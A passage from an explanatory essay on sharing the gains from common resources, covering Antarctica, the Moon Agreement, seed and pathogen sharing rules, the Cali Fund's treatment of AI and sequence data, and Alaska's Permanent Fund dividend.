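Antarctica is not legally governed as common heritage. The Antarctic Treaty's preamble refers to "the interest of all mankind", but Article IV leaves seven territorial claims in place, which the common heritage principle would not allow. No article gives other countries a share of the income from Antarctica.

In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that uninhabited lands such as Antarctica belonged to the international community, and that the countries occupying them should hand them to the UN or act as trustees for everyone else. The Assembly put Antarctica on its agenda the following year. Malaysia and its allies objected that a small group of mostly rich states was governing a continent, and might soon divide its minerals, without consulting other countries.

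The consultative parties answered that any UN member could join the treaty, and that a new negotiation might reopen the territorial disputes that Article IV had set aside. Most of them stopped taking part in the Assembly's votes on the subject. Their point about open membership was weak, since a country that could not afford a research programme would have no vote after joining. Their point about territorial disputes was stronger, because Malaysia could offer the seven claimants no reason to give up their claims and the Assembly had no power to make them.

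By 1989 the General Assembly was calling for Antarctica to become a "world park" for conservation, according to Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. The treaty states could meet that demand much more easily than one for shared ownership, and within two years they largely had. Malaysia itself joined the treaty in 2011, as a party without a vote.

### From mining rules to a mining ban

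When Malaysia began its campaign, the consultative parties were starting to negotiate rules for mining. After six years of talks, they adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in Wellington in June 1988. The convention was based on the assumption that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*.

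The convention could enter into force only if all seven states with territorial claims joined it, so each had a veto. On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a ban on mining instead. The French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined the initiative in August. Australia and France are both claimants, so their refusal kept the convention from taking effect.

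The other governments soon agreed. They negotiated a replacement in just under a year and adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991. Article 7 of the replacement, the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law edition), bans any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The Protocol entered into force in January 1998.

A ban was probably easier to agree on than a mining regime because governments didn't have to decide who owned the minerals, who would license the mines, or who would collect the royalties. They also gave up little, since no company was ready to mine in Antarctica at a profit. The ban has lasted, but it has never been tested by a deposit that someone could make money from.

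### What can change after 2048

Many people believe that the ban expires in 2048. In fact it has no expiry date, and in 2023 the treaty states adopted a declaration in Helsinki warning against this myth, as the South African news site Daily Maverick reported in *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*. What changes in 2048 is the procedure for lifting the ban. Article 25 of the Protocol and the British government's notes to its *Antarctic Act 2013* set out the main conditions:

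1. Until January 2048, any change to the Protocol needs the agreement of all the consultative parties.
2. After that, any consultative party may call a review conference. The conference can adopt a change by a majority of the parties, as long as the majority includes three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991.
3. A change that lifts the ban must come with a binding set of rules on mining, and those rules must protect the interests of claimants and non-claimants alike.
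4. The change takes effect only when three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 of the 1991 group.
5. If that has not happened within three years, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later.

The weak point is the right to withdraw. One country could block mining by refusing to ratify the change, but the others could then withdraw, in about 2053 at the earliest. Still, a government that wanted to mine could not act alone, because it would first have to persuade most of the parties to vote for mining and to agree on the kind of regime that collapsed in 1989. The Antarctic Treaty itself has had a similar review clause since 1991, and nobody has invoked it.

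### Shared knowledge and unshared krill

The Antarctic Treaty's clearest success in sharing benefits is in science. Countries can publish research results, such as ice-core measurements, and still use them. The treaty has no comparable arrangement for money. The mining ban rules out royalties, and no rule directs any of the revenue from krill fishing or tourism to countries that take no part in either.

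The most visible dispute is over fishing for krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), sets the fishing rules at annual meetings, and it too works by consensus. It last created a large marine reserve in 2016, in the Ross Sea. In October 2026 its members failed to agree on new reserves or revised fishing rules, even as pressure to expand the catch grew, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026). Waters off the western Antarctic Peninsula are among those left unprotected, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026).

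China and Russia have spent a decade blocking Antarctic marine reserves. Walters (2026), in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, reports that China now appears to have its own proposal for one, along with a bid to rewrite the conservation rules in ways similar to those Russia has sought. Decisions in the Antarctic system require consensus, which helped persuade rival powers to join because none could be outvoted, but which now also lets China and Russia block measures that most other members want.

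It also makes the group of voting states hard to enlarge. In 2024 the consultative parties failed to agree on admitting either Canada or Belarus. The treaty does not define "substantial" research, so parties can easily object to an applicant for political reasons.

Outsiders have had trouble following these arguments because the treaty's free exchange of information covers science but not diplomacy. Access improved somewhat after the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, when the treaty states released the minutes in record time following a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*).

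### The Moon Agreement

The Moon has a treaty much closer to what Malaysia wanted for Antarctica. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon but does not settle who may sell its minerals. In December 1979 the UN General Assembly adopted a further treaty to deal with the minerals, the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, which also covers every other body in the solar system except Earth.

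Article 11 of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. No state, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or "natural resources in place". The parties commit to setting up an international regime to govern mining when it "is about to become feasible". One of the regime's main purposes must be to share the benefits equitably among the parties, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have helped to explore the Moon.

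Article 11 sets no base or rate for payments under this principle and creates no body to collect them. It also leaves unclear whether a country may start mining before the regime exists. The words "in place" suggest that someone could own minerals once they had dug them up, but the promise to create a regime suggests that they should wait for it.

The Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon entered into force in July 1984, after the fifth ratification. The United Nations lists 17 parties, including Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands and Pakistan. France and India signed in the early 1980s but never ratified. The Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan have all landed spacecraft safely on the Moon, and none is a party. Mayer (2022), in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*, adds that no state that launches its own astronauts has ratified it.

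The Moon Agreement had 18 parties until Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, a year after giving notice. According to Wedenig and Nelson of McGill University, in *The Moon Agreement*, this was the first withdrawal from any of the five UN space treaties. The Saudi government gave no reason. Less than six months before giving notice, it had signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring the Moon. In *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, Listner found the move unsurprising given that signing and the country's plans for its space industry.

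### Why the countries that could get there stayed out

The usual explanation for why few states joined the Moon agreement is its common heritage clause. The International Trade Centre's summary of the *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* gives the clause as the main reason neither the United States nor Russia signed. In 1979 diplomats were still negotiating the seabed treaty, with its international mining company and its duty to hand over technology, and American opponents feared something similar in space. The L5 Society, a group of space settlement enthusiasts, lobbied the Senate against the Agreement.

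Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) consider most of the criticism unjustified. They argue that agreed legal principles would help attract the large investments that lunar exploration needs. They have a point, because Article 11 is milder than its reputation. It imposes no fee and provides for special consideration for the countries that explore the Moon.

But Article 11's vagueness, which makes it mild, also made it risky to sign. A space power would have promised to help create a regime whose terms were still to be negotiated with many countries that had no rockets and good reason to ask for a large share. It would have gained very little in return, since the Outer Space Treaty already gave it free access to the Moon. The United States turned down both the seabed treaty, which set out the payments in detail, and the Moon Agreement, which left them undecided. This suggests that American governments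 objected to needing other countries' permission as well as to the size of the payments.

Wedenig and Nelson raise a more cynical possibility, that both powers may have wanted to keep the UN's space committee busy with something harmless. The Soviet Union had asked the UN to prepare a Moon treaty in May 1971, as Dula records. In a memorandum that September, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, described the Soviet treaty as "proposed largely as a time consumer" and recorded that the United States would support it. The memorandum suggests that neither government began with much enthusiasm, though it cannot fully explain a text that diplomats went on negotiating until 1979.

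Sharing rules may be easiest to agree on before there is any money, while nobody knows who will gain. The Moon Agreement came decades before any lunar mining, but everyone in 1979 already knew which two countries could reach the Moon. The Antarctic Treaty's drafters faced a similar imbalance, but they started with the countries that were already there and asked none of them to give up a claim.

### National mining laws and the Artemis Accords

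Some governments have since written their own rules. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell the resources they extract in space. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. These laws give companies a form of legal title without requiring them to pay other countries. In a 2020 executive order, President Trump expressly rejected the Moon Agreement and blamed uncertainty about space resources for discouraging companies.

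The United States launched the Artemis Accords the same year. Signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" (quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*). They also promise to report their extraction to the UN and to help develop international rules. Wedenig and Nelson take this to mean that the signatories intend to start extracting before those rules exist.

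| | Moon Agreement | Artemis Accords |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding treaty | Political commitment |
| Countries | 17 parties | 77 signatories |
| Mining | Under an international regime that does not yet exist | Allowed, if consistent with the Outer Space Treaty |
| What countries share | Benefits from resources, on terms to be agreed | Scientific data, with no duty to share income |

The Accords had 60 signatories in January 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026). Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October, as Shaw (2026) reports in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*. The Accords thus gained 17 signatories in nine months, as many as the Moon Agreement has parties after 47 years. This comparison makes the Accords look stronger than they are, because signing them creates no legal obligation and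 doesn't require a space programme.

Several countries have joined both the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords. Türkiye, a party to the Agreement, signed the Accords in August 2026, according to NASA (2026). Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands had signed earlier. Australia has told the UN's space committee that it considers the two compatible. That position is defensible while nobody is mining the Moon, because the Accords do not rule out later rules for sharing the gains. It would be harder to defend if a company began selling lunar minerals and a developing country asked for its share.

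The UN committee is still discussing the rules. It held an interim meeting on 24 September 2026, the first of six planned, as Ünüvar (2026) notes in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*. The committee also works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and China are all members, so any one of them can block a proposal to share the income.

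## Seeds, viruses and genetic sequences: access in return for payment

Plant breeders, vaccine makers and drug companies rely on biological material that other people collected. Rules for sharing the gains from it therefore apply to industries that already make money, unlike the rules for the seabed and the Moon. Governments have written three sets of these rules since 2001, for seeds, influenza viruses and genetic sequences. Each includes a contribute-back condition, though the one for sequences is only a request. Manufacturers have paid more than $200 million under the influenza rules. Seed companies have paid very little, and companies that use genetic sequences had paid $7,085 by October 2026.

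Much of the difference depends on whether users need something that somebody can withhold. A vaccine maker has long needed virus samples from a laboratory network, but a seed company can often find the same plant elsewhere, and anyone with an internet connection can download a gene sequence.

### Seeds under a standard contract

Modern crops have ancestors from all over the world, and a wheat variety on sale today may descend from dozens of older varieties. Under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, each state has authority over its own genetic resources, and users are expected to make a deal with the country that provides them. It would be impractical for breeders to negotiate a separate deal for every ancestor of every variety.

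The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture replaced many of those deals with a common pool. Members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization adopted it in November 2001. The pool covers 64 crops and forages, including wheat, rice, maize and potatoes, but excludes others such as soybeans and tomatoes. Governments contributed their public seed collections, and international research centres added theirs.

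Anyone who takes a sample accepts a standard contract dating from 2006. A breeder who wants a wheat line that resists rust, a fungal disease, gets it from the seed bank free or for a small handling charge. The breeder may use it for research, breeding and training, but may not claim rights that would stop others from getting the same line. Anyone who receives the line from the breeder must accept the same terms. What a company later owes depends on how it sells the varieties it breeds from the sample.

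| How the company sells the new variety | What it owes |
|---|---|
| With restrictions that stop others from using it for research and breeding, such as a patent | 0.77 percent of the variety's sales |
| With no such restrictions | Nothing, though the contract encourages a voluntary payment |
| Either way, if the company has chosen the crop-wide option | 0.5 percent of its sales of all varieties of that crop, for ten years |

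The 0.77 percent figure is 1.1 percent of sales after a 30 percent deduction. A company that sold $10 million of patented wheat seed in a year would owe $77,000.

The reasoning behind the first two rows is sound. A breeder who leaves a new variety open to other breeders has already given something back, because they can build on it, while a breeder who closes it off pays money instead. Some software licences follow similar reasoning. But breeders can choose whether to close off a variety, and most seed companies can make good money without doing so and therefore without triggering the payment.

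They can do so because a patent is only one way to protect a plant. Many countries also offer plant breeders' rights, which stop competitors from selling a variety's seed but let them breed from it. Under the contract, a variety protected this way still counts as available to others, so its owner can keep competitors from selling it and owe nothing.

A company can also avoid the contract. It may use its own collection from before 2006, or it may breed from competitors' varieties, which breeders' rights allow. Increasingly, it can look up a useful gene in a public database and edit its own plants' DNA to match. The contract covers seeds and other plant material, and governments have argued for years over whether it should also cover the genetic information in them.

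In 2009 the treaty's governing body aimed to raise $116 million for its Benefit-sharing Fund within five years, but it raised only a fraction of that. Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable breeder, made the first sizeable compulsory payment, about $119,000, in 2018. Governments have supplied nearly all of the fund's money. Norway, for example, contributes a sum equal to 0.1 percent of the value of the seed sold there, so its taxpayers cover a charge that other countries had expected companies to pay.

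Some of the delay was unavoidable, because turning a seed-bank sample into a commercial variety often takes a decade or more. As with Antarctic science, sharing the resource has worked much better than sharing the income from it, and the pool has done a great deal of good without the money. Seed banks and research centres have sent out more than six million samples under the contract, many to public breeders in developing countries.

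Governments began negotiating reforms in 2013. A package seemed close to completion, but talks failed in Rome in 2019, largely over genetic sequences and payment rates. The governing body took up the reform again in Lima in November 2025. The main proposal was a subscription, under which a company would pay a small percentage of its total seed sales each year for access to the whole pool. The negotiators also considered extending the pool to more crops and including payments for genetic sequences.

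A subscription would close the largest loophole, because a company would owe the same amount whether or not it patented anything. Nobody would have to trace a sample through decades of crosses, either. But companies would have to choose to subscribe. A company with a large collection of its own might prefer to do without the pool, and more companies would do so as the price rose.

### Influenza viruses and the vaccine makers

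Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need new samples. Since 1952, national laboratories have sent samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network tracks the viruses, recommends which strains to put in vaccines, and prepares versions that manufacturers can grow. For decades the laboratories asked for nothing in return.

Indonesia, which at the time had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending virus samples around the start of 2007. It had learned that a foreign company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and expected that Indonesians would be unable to get or afford it. Its government argued that the virus was a national genetic resource. Other countries worried that without the samples they would miss the start of a pandemic.

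The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO member states vote, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011 after four years of negotiations. It covers influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic, but not seasonal ones. The framework is not a treaty, so it does not bind companies by itself. They take on legal duties when they sign a contract with the WHO to receive virus samples.

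A company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of six commitments:

1. Donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it comes off the production line.
2. Reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO to buy at affordable prices.
3. Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral drugs.
4. Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices.
5. License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms.
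6. License it to them without royalties.

Makers of diagnostic tests need to accept only one commitment, from a list that partly overlaps with this one. The WHO's contracts with most of the large vaccine manufacturers should give it several hundred million doses in a pandemic.

No influenza pandemic has happened since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. A government might also stop them. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, Australia had its domestic manufacturer supply Australians before exporting vaccine to the United States. A contract between the WHO and a company does not prevent the country where the factory is located from doing the same.

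The money has been more dependable. Manufacturers that use the WHO's network also pay an annual "partnership contribution", which began in 2012. These payments are supposed to cover half of the network's running costs. The WHO put those costs at about $56.5 million a year, so the companies' share is about $28 million, which they divide according to their sales of influenza products. The WHO spends most of it on laboratories and surveillance, especially in developing countries, and keeps some in reserve for a pandemic. By the early 2020s the companies had paid more than $200 million.

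Vaccine makers paid when seed companies did not, partly because they depended on the network. It supplied viruses for their ordinary seasonal vaccines as well as for rare pandemic ones, and Indonesia had just shown that the supply could stop. Vaccine makers were also few and already known to regulators, so a company could not use the network unnoticed. The price was also low, at well under 1 percent of worldwide influenza vaccine sales.

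The way payments are calculated probably also helped. The WHO sets a fixed total and divides it among companies by sales, so nobody has to work out how much an Indonesian or Vietnamese virus contributed to a particular vaccine. The drawback is that the WHO bases the total on the cost of running laboratories, regardless of the companies' profits. The contribution maintains the shared resource, which is a more modest aim than giving the public a share of the gains.

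Genetic technology may weaken the arrangement. In spring 2013, Chinese scientists posted the sequences of a new bird flu virus, H7N9, in an online database. Researchers at the drug company Novartis and the J. Craig Venter Institute used them to build a vaccine virus within days, without waiting for a sample. The 2011 framework defines biological materials and genetic sequences separately, and its contract applies to the materials. A company that needs only the sequence has much less reason to sign the contract.

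### The pandemic agreement and its annex

The influenza framework did not help countries that could not get Covid-19 vaccines, because it does not cover coronaviruses. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a broader treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which provides for a system to share dangerous pathogens and the benefits from using them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that, or 10 percent of production, and sell the rest to the WHO at affordable prices.

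Governments could not agree on how the system would work, so they adopted the treaty and left those rules for an annex. They asked negotiators to bring the annex to the Assembly in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the treaty until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before the treaty, including the 20 percent commitment, takes effect.

The annex must specify who has to sign a contract, what manufacturers pay between pandemics, and the terms for using sequences. Many developing countries want users to identify themselves and accept binding terms before getting access. Drug companies and several richer governments fear that such conditions would slow research just when speed matters most. Their fear is reasonable, because the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the first genome of the Covid-19 virus in January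 2020. But Indonesia's experience supports the developing countries' position, because once a company has the sequence, the country that supplied it has nothing left to bargain with.

The United States may hold out here too. In January 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving the WHO, and it stopped taking part in the negotiations. American manufacturers could still sign contracts with the WHO, but their government would have no duty to encourage them or to let the doses leave the country.

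### The Cali Fund

The biodiversity negotiators faced the same problem on a larger scale with "digital sequence information", a term that covers DNA sequences and related data from plants, animals, fungi and microbes. Companies developing drugs, cosmetics and biotechnology products have used open genetic databases for free, as Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) notes, and many have made a lot of money from the results. Under the original rules of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a company that collected a plant in Colombia was expected to negotiate with Colombia, but had nobody to negotiate with if it only downloaded the plant's genetic sequence.

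In December 2022 the Convention's members agreed to set up a single worldwide mechanism instead. They settled its main terms in November 2024 at their conference in Cali, Colombia (COP16), and the Cali Fund opened in February 2025. The suggested payment is 1 percent of a company's annual profit or 0.1 percent of its revenue. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10 percent of revenue. A company with a higher profit margin would pay less under the revenue rate, and a company that made a loss would owe nothing under the profit rate.

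The industries that should pay under the rules include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) points out that they also include artificial intelligence. Small companies are exempt, because the rules expect payment only from companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public research institutes are also exempt.

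The UN hoped to raise between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Raising even $1 billion at 0.1 percent of revenue would require companies with combined annual sales of $1 trillion to pay in full. By the end of 2025 the fund had received $1,000, from the British company TierraViva AI, and had paid nothing out. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) records that the contribution earned $7 in interest and that the office deducted a $10 fee, which left $997.

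Two more companies had contributed by 20 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix, also British, paid $5,000 and E-BIOM, from Belgium, paid $1,085, bringing the total to $7,085. Two others had promised a further $3,571. If Prozomix followed the suggested revenue rate, its sales were about $5 million, a tenth of the sales threshold. The companies that have paid thus appear much smaller than those the fund was meant for, and may not have been expected to pay.

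### Why companies can decline to pay

A conference of governments cannot tax companies, but its members could have promised each other to pass national laws requiring payment. At Cali they agreed only that companies "should" contribute, and invited governments to encourage them. Sherrington and Healy report fierce lobbying by the drug industry at the conference. In the AFP story in The Straits Times, Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had a law to encourage contributions, or was even discussing one.

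This gives each company a reason to wait. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, said a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. A company that paid 1 percent of its profit would get a certificate and some good publicity, but no new access, since the databases are already open to everyone.

The certificate is supposed to show that the company has met its obligations for the sequences it used. But several countries have their own benefit-sharing laws, and companies worry that these countries would ignore the certificate and charge them again. The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, which represents drug companies at the UN, wanted a guarantee that a contribution would replace any payment due under other laws. That seems fair, since a company that has paid its share into a worldwide fund should not have to buy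 the same permission from each country.

The federation's other objections are weaker. It called the rates "commercially unrealistic" and asked that companies be free to choose how much to give, according to Sherrington and Healy. Companies already have that freedom, and the largest have chosen to give nothing. The federation also complained that the mechanism relies on "inaccurate assumptions about how data is used in the discovery of medicines". That may be partly true, since sequences matter far more to some drugs than to others. But if the assumptions were the main obstacle, companies could have paid a smaller amount based on what they thought the data was worth.

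Companies also say they want safeguards on how the fund spends the money. Half of it must support Indigenous peoples and local communities, who look after much of the world's biodiversity. The members have not yet agreed on a formula for dividing the other half among countries, but governments considered an interim one at COP17, which ended in Yerevan, Armenia, on 31 October 2026. The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would divide 70 percent of the countries' half according to an index of each country's biodiversity and 20 percent equally among all eligible countries. The remaining 10 percent would favour countries with low incomes.

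This formula mostly rewards countries for having a lot of wildlife, whether or not anyone has used its genes. It therefore doesn't pay countries according to their contribution, even though that contribution is the reason for charging companies. Doing so would require counting how often companies used sequences from each country, which nobody can do.

Under the draft, the fund would have to reach $150 million to make payments before a permanent formula is ready. At the rate money arrived in the fund's first twenty months, that would take about 35,000 years.

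The draft also reaffirmed the suggested rates and proposed a working group to develop the mechanism further. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts in Yerevan, but it describes the fund as "nearly empty". Money for nature was available from other sources. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding announced around the conference, including $560 million through the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that governments finance. The Cali Fund was supposed to make the companies that profit from nature pay as well, but so far they have not.

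### Tracing use in an open database

Three large databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, hold most public genetic sequences and exchange their contents daily. Anyone can download the data without registering. Scientists defend this openness because a sequence on its own reveals little. A researcher learns what a gene does mainly by comparing it with thousands of similar genes from other species, and every missing sequence makes the comparison worse.

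The same openness makes it nearly impossible to follow a sequence from the database to a product. Database operators do not know who most of their users are. Those users can copy the data and share it, and after that nobody has a record of what happens to it. Even a company that wanted to report its use honestly would struggle. If its scientists designed an enzyme after comparing 10,000 natural ones, they could not sensibly say which of them should qualify for a share of the sales.

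Registration would solve part of the problem. GISAID, the database in which the Chinese scientists posted the H7N9 sequences, requires users to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and not pass it on to outsiders. Many governments have been more willing to share virus sequences on those terms. But registration shows only who took the data, not what they made with it, and it would do little about the enormous number of sequences that people have already copied.

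The Cali Fund avoids tracing. A company in a listed industry that uses any sequence data should pay a percentage of its total profit or revenue, regardless of which sequences it used or how often. Accountants already know those figures, so the charge would be easy to calculate. The drawback is that a cosmetics company that used sequence data for one face cream would pay at the same rate as a biotechnology company whose every product depended on such data.

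The Yerevan draft raises the possibility of basing payments on particular products and services instead. That would be fairer to the cosmetics company, but someone would have to decide which products depended on sequence data, a question the flat rate was designed to avoid. The company would know far more about that than anyone checking its answer, and it would have a strong incentive to leave products out. As seed companies have shown, much can escape a charge that applies only to certain products.

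### What the rules mean for AI companies

Developers now train AI models on genetic sequences much as they train language models on text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, was trained on more than 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Such models can help scientists predict the effects of mutations or design new proteins. Like language models, they do not record which training examples shaped a given answer.

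The Cali Fund's list covers companies that sell information, scientific or technical services related to sequence data, expressly including artificial intelligence. A large company that trains a model on public sequences and sells access to it should therefore pay at the same rate as a drug company, although it can refuse, like any other company on the list. The rules do not require developers to disclose which sequences they used. It is also unclear how the rules would apply to a general-purpose chatbot that was trained partly on public biology databases but whose revenue came mostly from writing emails and computer code.

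The hardest case is a company that uses a model without using the data it was trained on. Suppose a non-profit institute trains a protein model on public sequences and gives it away, and a drug company uses the model to design a medicine that earns it $1 billion. If only direct use of the sequences counts, neither owes anything, because the institute has no profit to share and the drug company never accessed the database. If indirect use also counts, the drug company would have to pay, but so might every other business that uses software containing such a model.

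Governments have not decided which uses the rules cover. The rules refer to "direct and indirect use", and the Convention on Biological Diversity draft invited governments, companies and others to give their views on what the phrase means. The proposed working group would consider these views and make recommendations to the next conference, which Ecuador will host in 2028.

The public text that language models learn from is as easy to copy as genetic sequence data and as hard to trace, but access to it is harder to control. Most sequences pass through a few publicly funded databases, and the governments that fund these databases could ask users for their names or require payment for access. Public text is spread across millions of websites with different owners, and no government or institution controls access to all of it.

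## Alaska and Norway: turning oil into public income

Governments can stop a company from drilling an oil well far more easily than they can stop anyone from copying a web page or a gene sequence. Alaska and Norway used that power to collect a large part of their oil income, and each saved some of it in a sovereign wealth fund. Alaska has sent an equal payment to nearly every resident each year since 1982. Norway instead uses its fund to cover about a quarter of the national budget. These sums are large for benefit-sharing. Even Alaska's 2026 dividend, one of its smallest when adjusted for inflation, cost the state about $600 million, three times what vaccine makers paid in a decade for access to influenza viruses.

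### Alaska's oil and the 1976 amendment

When Alaska became a state in 1959, Congress let it choose more than 100 million acres of federal land and required it to keep the mineral rights. The state picked land at Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast, where companies found North America's largest oil field in 1968. The oil therefore belonged to the state government, and companies had to buy leases, pay a royalty on what they pumped, and pay taxes.

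In a single auction in 1969, oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling rights, several times the state's annual budget. Legislators spent the money within a few years, and many Alaskans thought they had wasted it. In November 1976, before oil began to flow through the new pipeline, voters approved a constitutional amendment to stop politicians from spending some of the coming income.

The amendment requires the state to deposit at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income in the Alaska Permanent Fund. It does not cover oil taxes, so most of Alaska's oil income has always gone directly into the state budget. The state may invest the fund's principal, which consists of these deposits and anything the legislature adds, but may not spend it. The legislature may spend the investment earnings, which go into a separate account called the earnings reserve.

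The fund began with $734,000 and was worth $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That is about $124,000 for each of the state's 740,000 residents.

### An equal cheque, and how it shrank

In 1980 the legislature created a dividend, which the amendment had not mentioned, partly to give voters a reason to defend the fund. The first plan would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood, so someone who had lived in Alaska since 1959 would have received $1,050 and a recent arrival $50. The state argued that this rewarded people for what they had contributed to Alaska. Two newcomers, Ronald and Patricia Zobel, sued, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court struck down the plan because it treated citizens unequally based on when they had arrived.

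Alaska switched to equal payments and sent out the first cheques, for $1,000 each, that year. Children qualify as well as adults. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay.

For more than thirty years, Alaska calculated the dividend by a formula in ordinary law. It set aside roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings over five years and divided the money equally among everyone who qualified. Legislators left the formula unchanged while oil revenue funded the government. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so it had little other revenue when oil prices collapsed in 2014.

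In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the governor in 2017 because the constitution protects the principal but does not guarantee a dividend. Since then, legislators have set the amount in budget negotiations (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024). The old formula is still in law, but they do not follow it.

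A 2018 law changed the yearly amount the state may draw from the fund to a "percent of market value," now 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. Averaging makes the draw predictable, and the percentage limit, if legislators follow it, prevents them from emptying the earnings reserve in a good year. But the law did not divide the draw between dividends and public services, so spending more on one now leaves less for the other.

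| Year | Dividend | Energy relief | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about $2,630 | about $650 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

The figures for the last three years come from state announcements, most recently the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Those for 2022 and 2023 are from the Juneau Empire, which called the 2023 dividend one of the year's biggest battles in the legislature. The energy relief is extra money that legislators add when oil revenue is high. In 2026 it came from the jump in oil prices during the Iran war, as Sabbatini reports in the Juneau Independent. After inflation, the $1,000 dividend in 2025 was the lowest ever, and the same amount in 2026 was worth even less.

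The fund was doing well throughout. The old formula would have paid about $3,800 per person in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), at a total cost of some $2.3 billion. That is about 60 percent of the $3.8 billion the fund sent to the state that fiscal year. For the year that began in July 2026, Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) puts the transfer to the state at $4 billion. About 15 percent of that goes to the $1,000 dividends, and the rest pays for schools, health care, prisons and other services. The fund now supplies about two-thirds of the money that legislators can spend freely.

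Whether this is unfair depends on what would replace the money. Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (Keithley, 2026) that cutting them to fund the government hits poorer and middle-income families hardest. Taking $1,000 from everyone's dividend works like a tax of $1,000 per person. A family of four loses $4,000, which is a much larger share of a cleaner's income than of a surgeon's. He is right about the effect of the cut, though poorer families also depend more on public services. An income tax would fund those services without cutting dividends, but legislators have been unwilling to bring one back.

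The division between principal and earnings has also caused problems. Inflation erodes the principal unless legislators move some earnings into it, and they have moved none for two years in a row, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). The yearly draw can come only from the earnings reserve, so after a few bad years in the markets, the state could be unable to pay dividends or balance its budget even though it owns a fund worth tens of billions. The fund's trustees want to merge the two accounts and put the 5 percent limit in the constitution, which would require another public vote.

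### What the dividend did to work and poverty

A common objection to paying everyone is that people will work less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Every Alaskan became eligible at once, so they had no ineligible Alaskans to compare with. They used a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states whose workforces had resembled Alaska's before 1982. They estimated the dividend's effect as the difference between Alaska and this mix after 1982.

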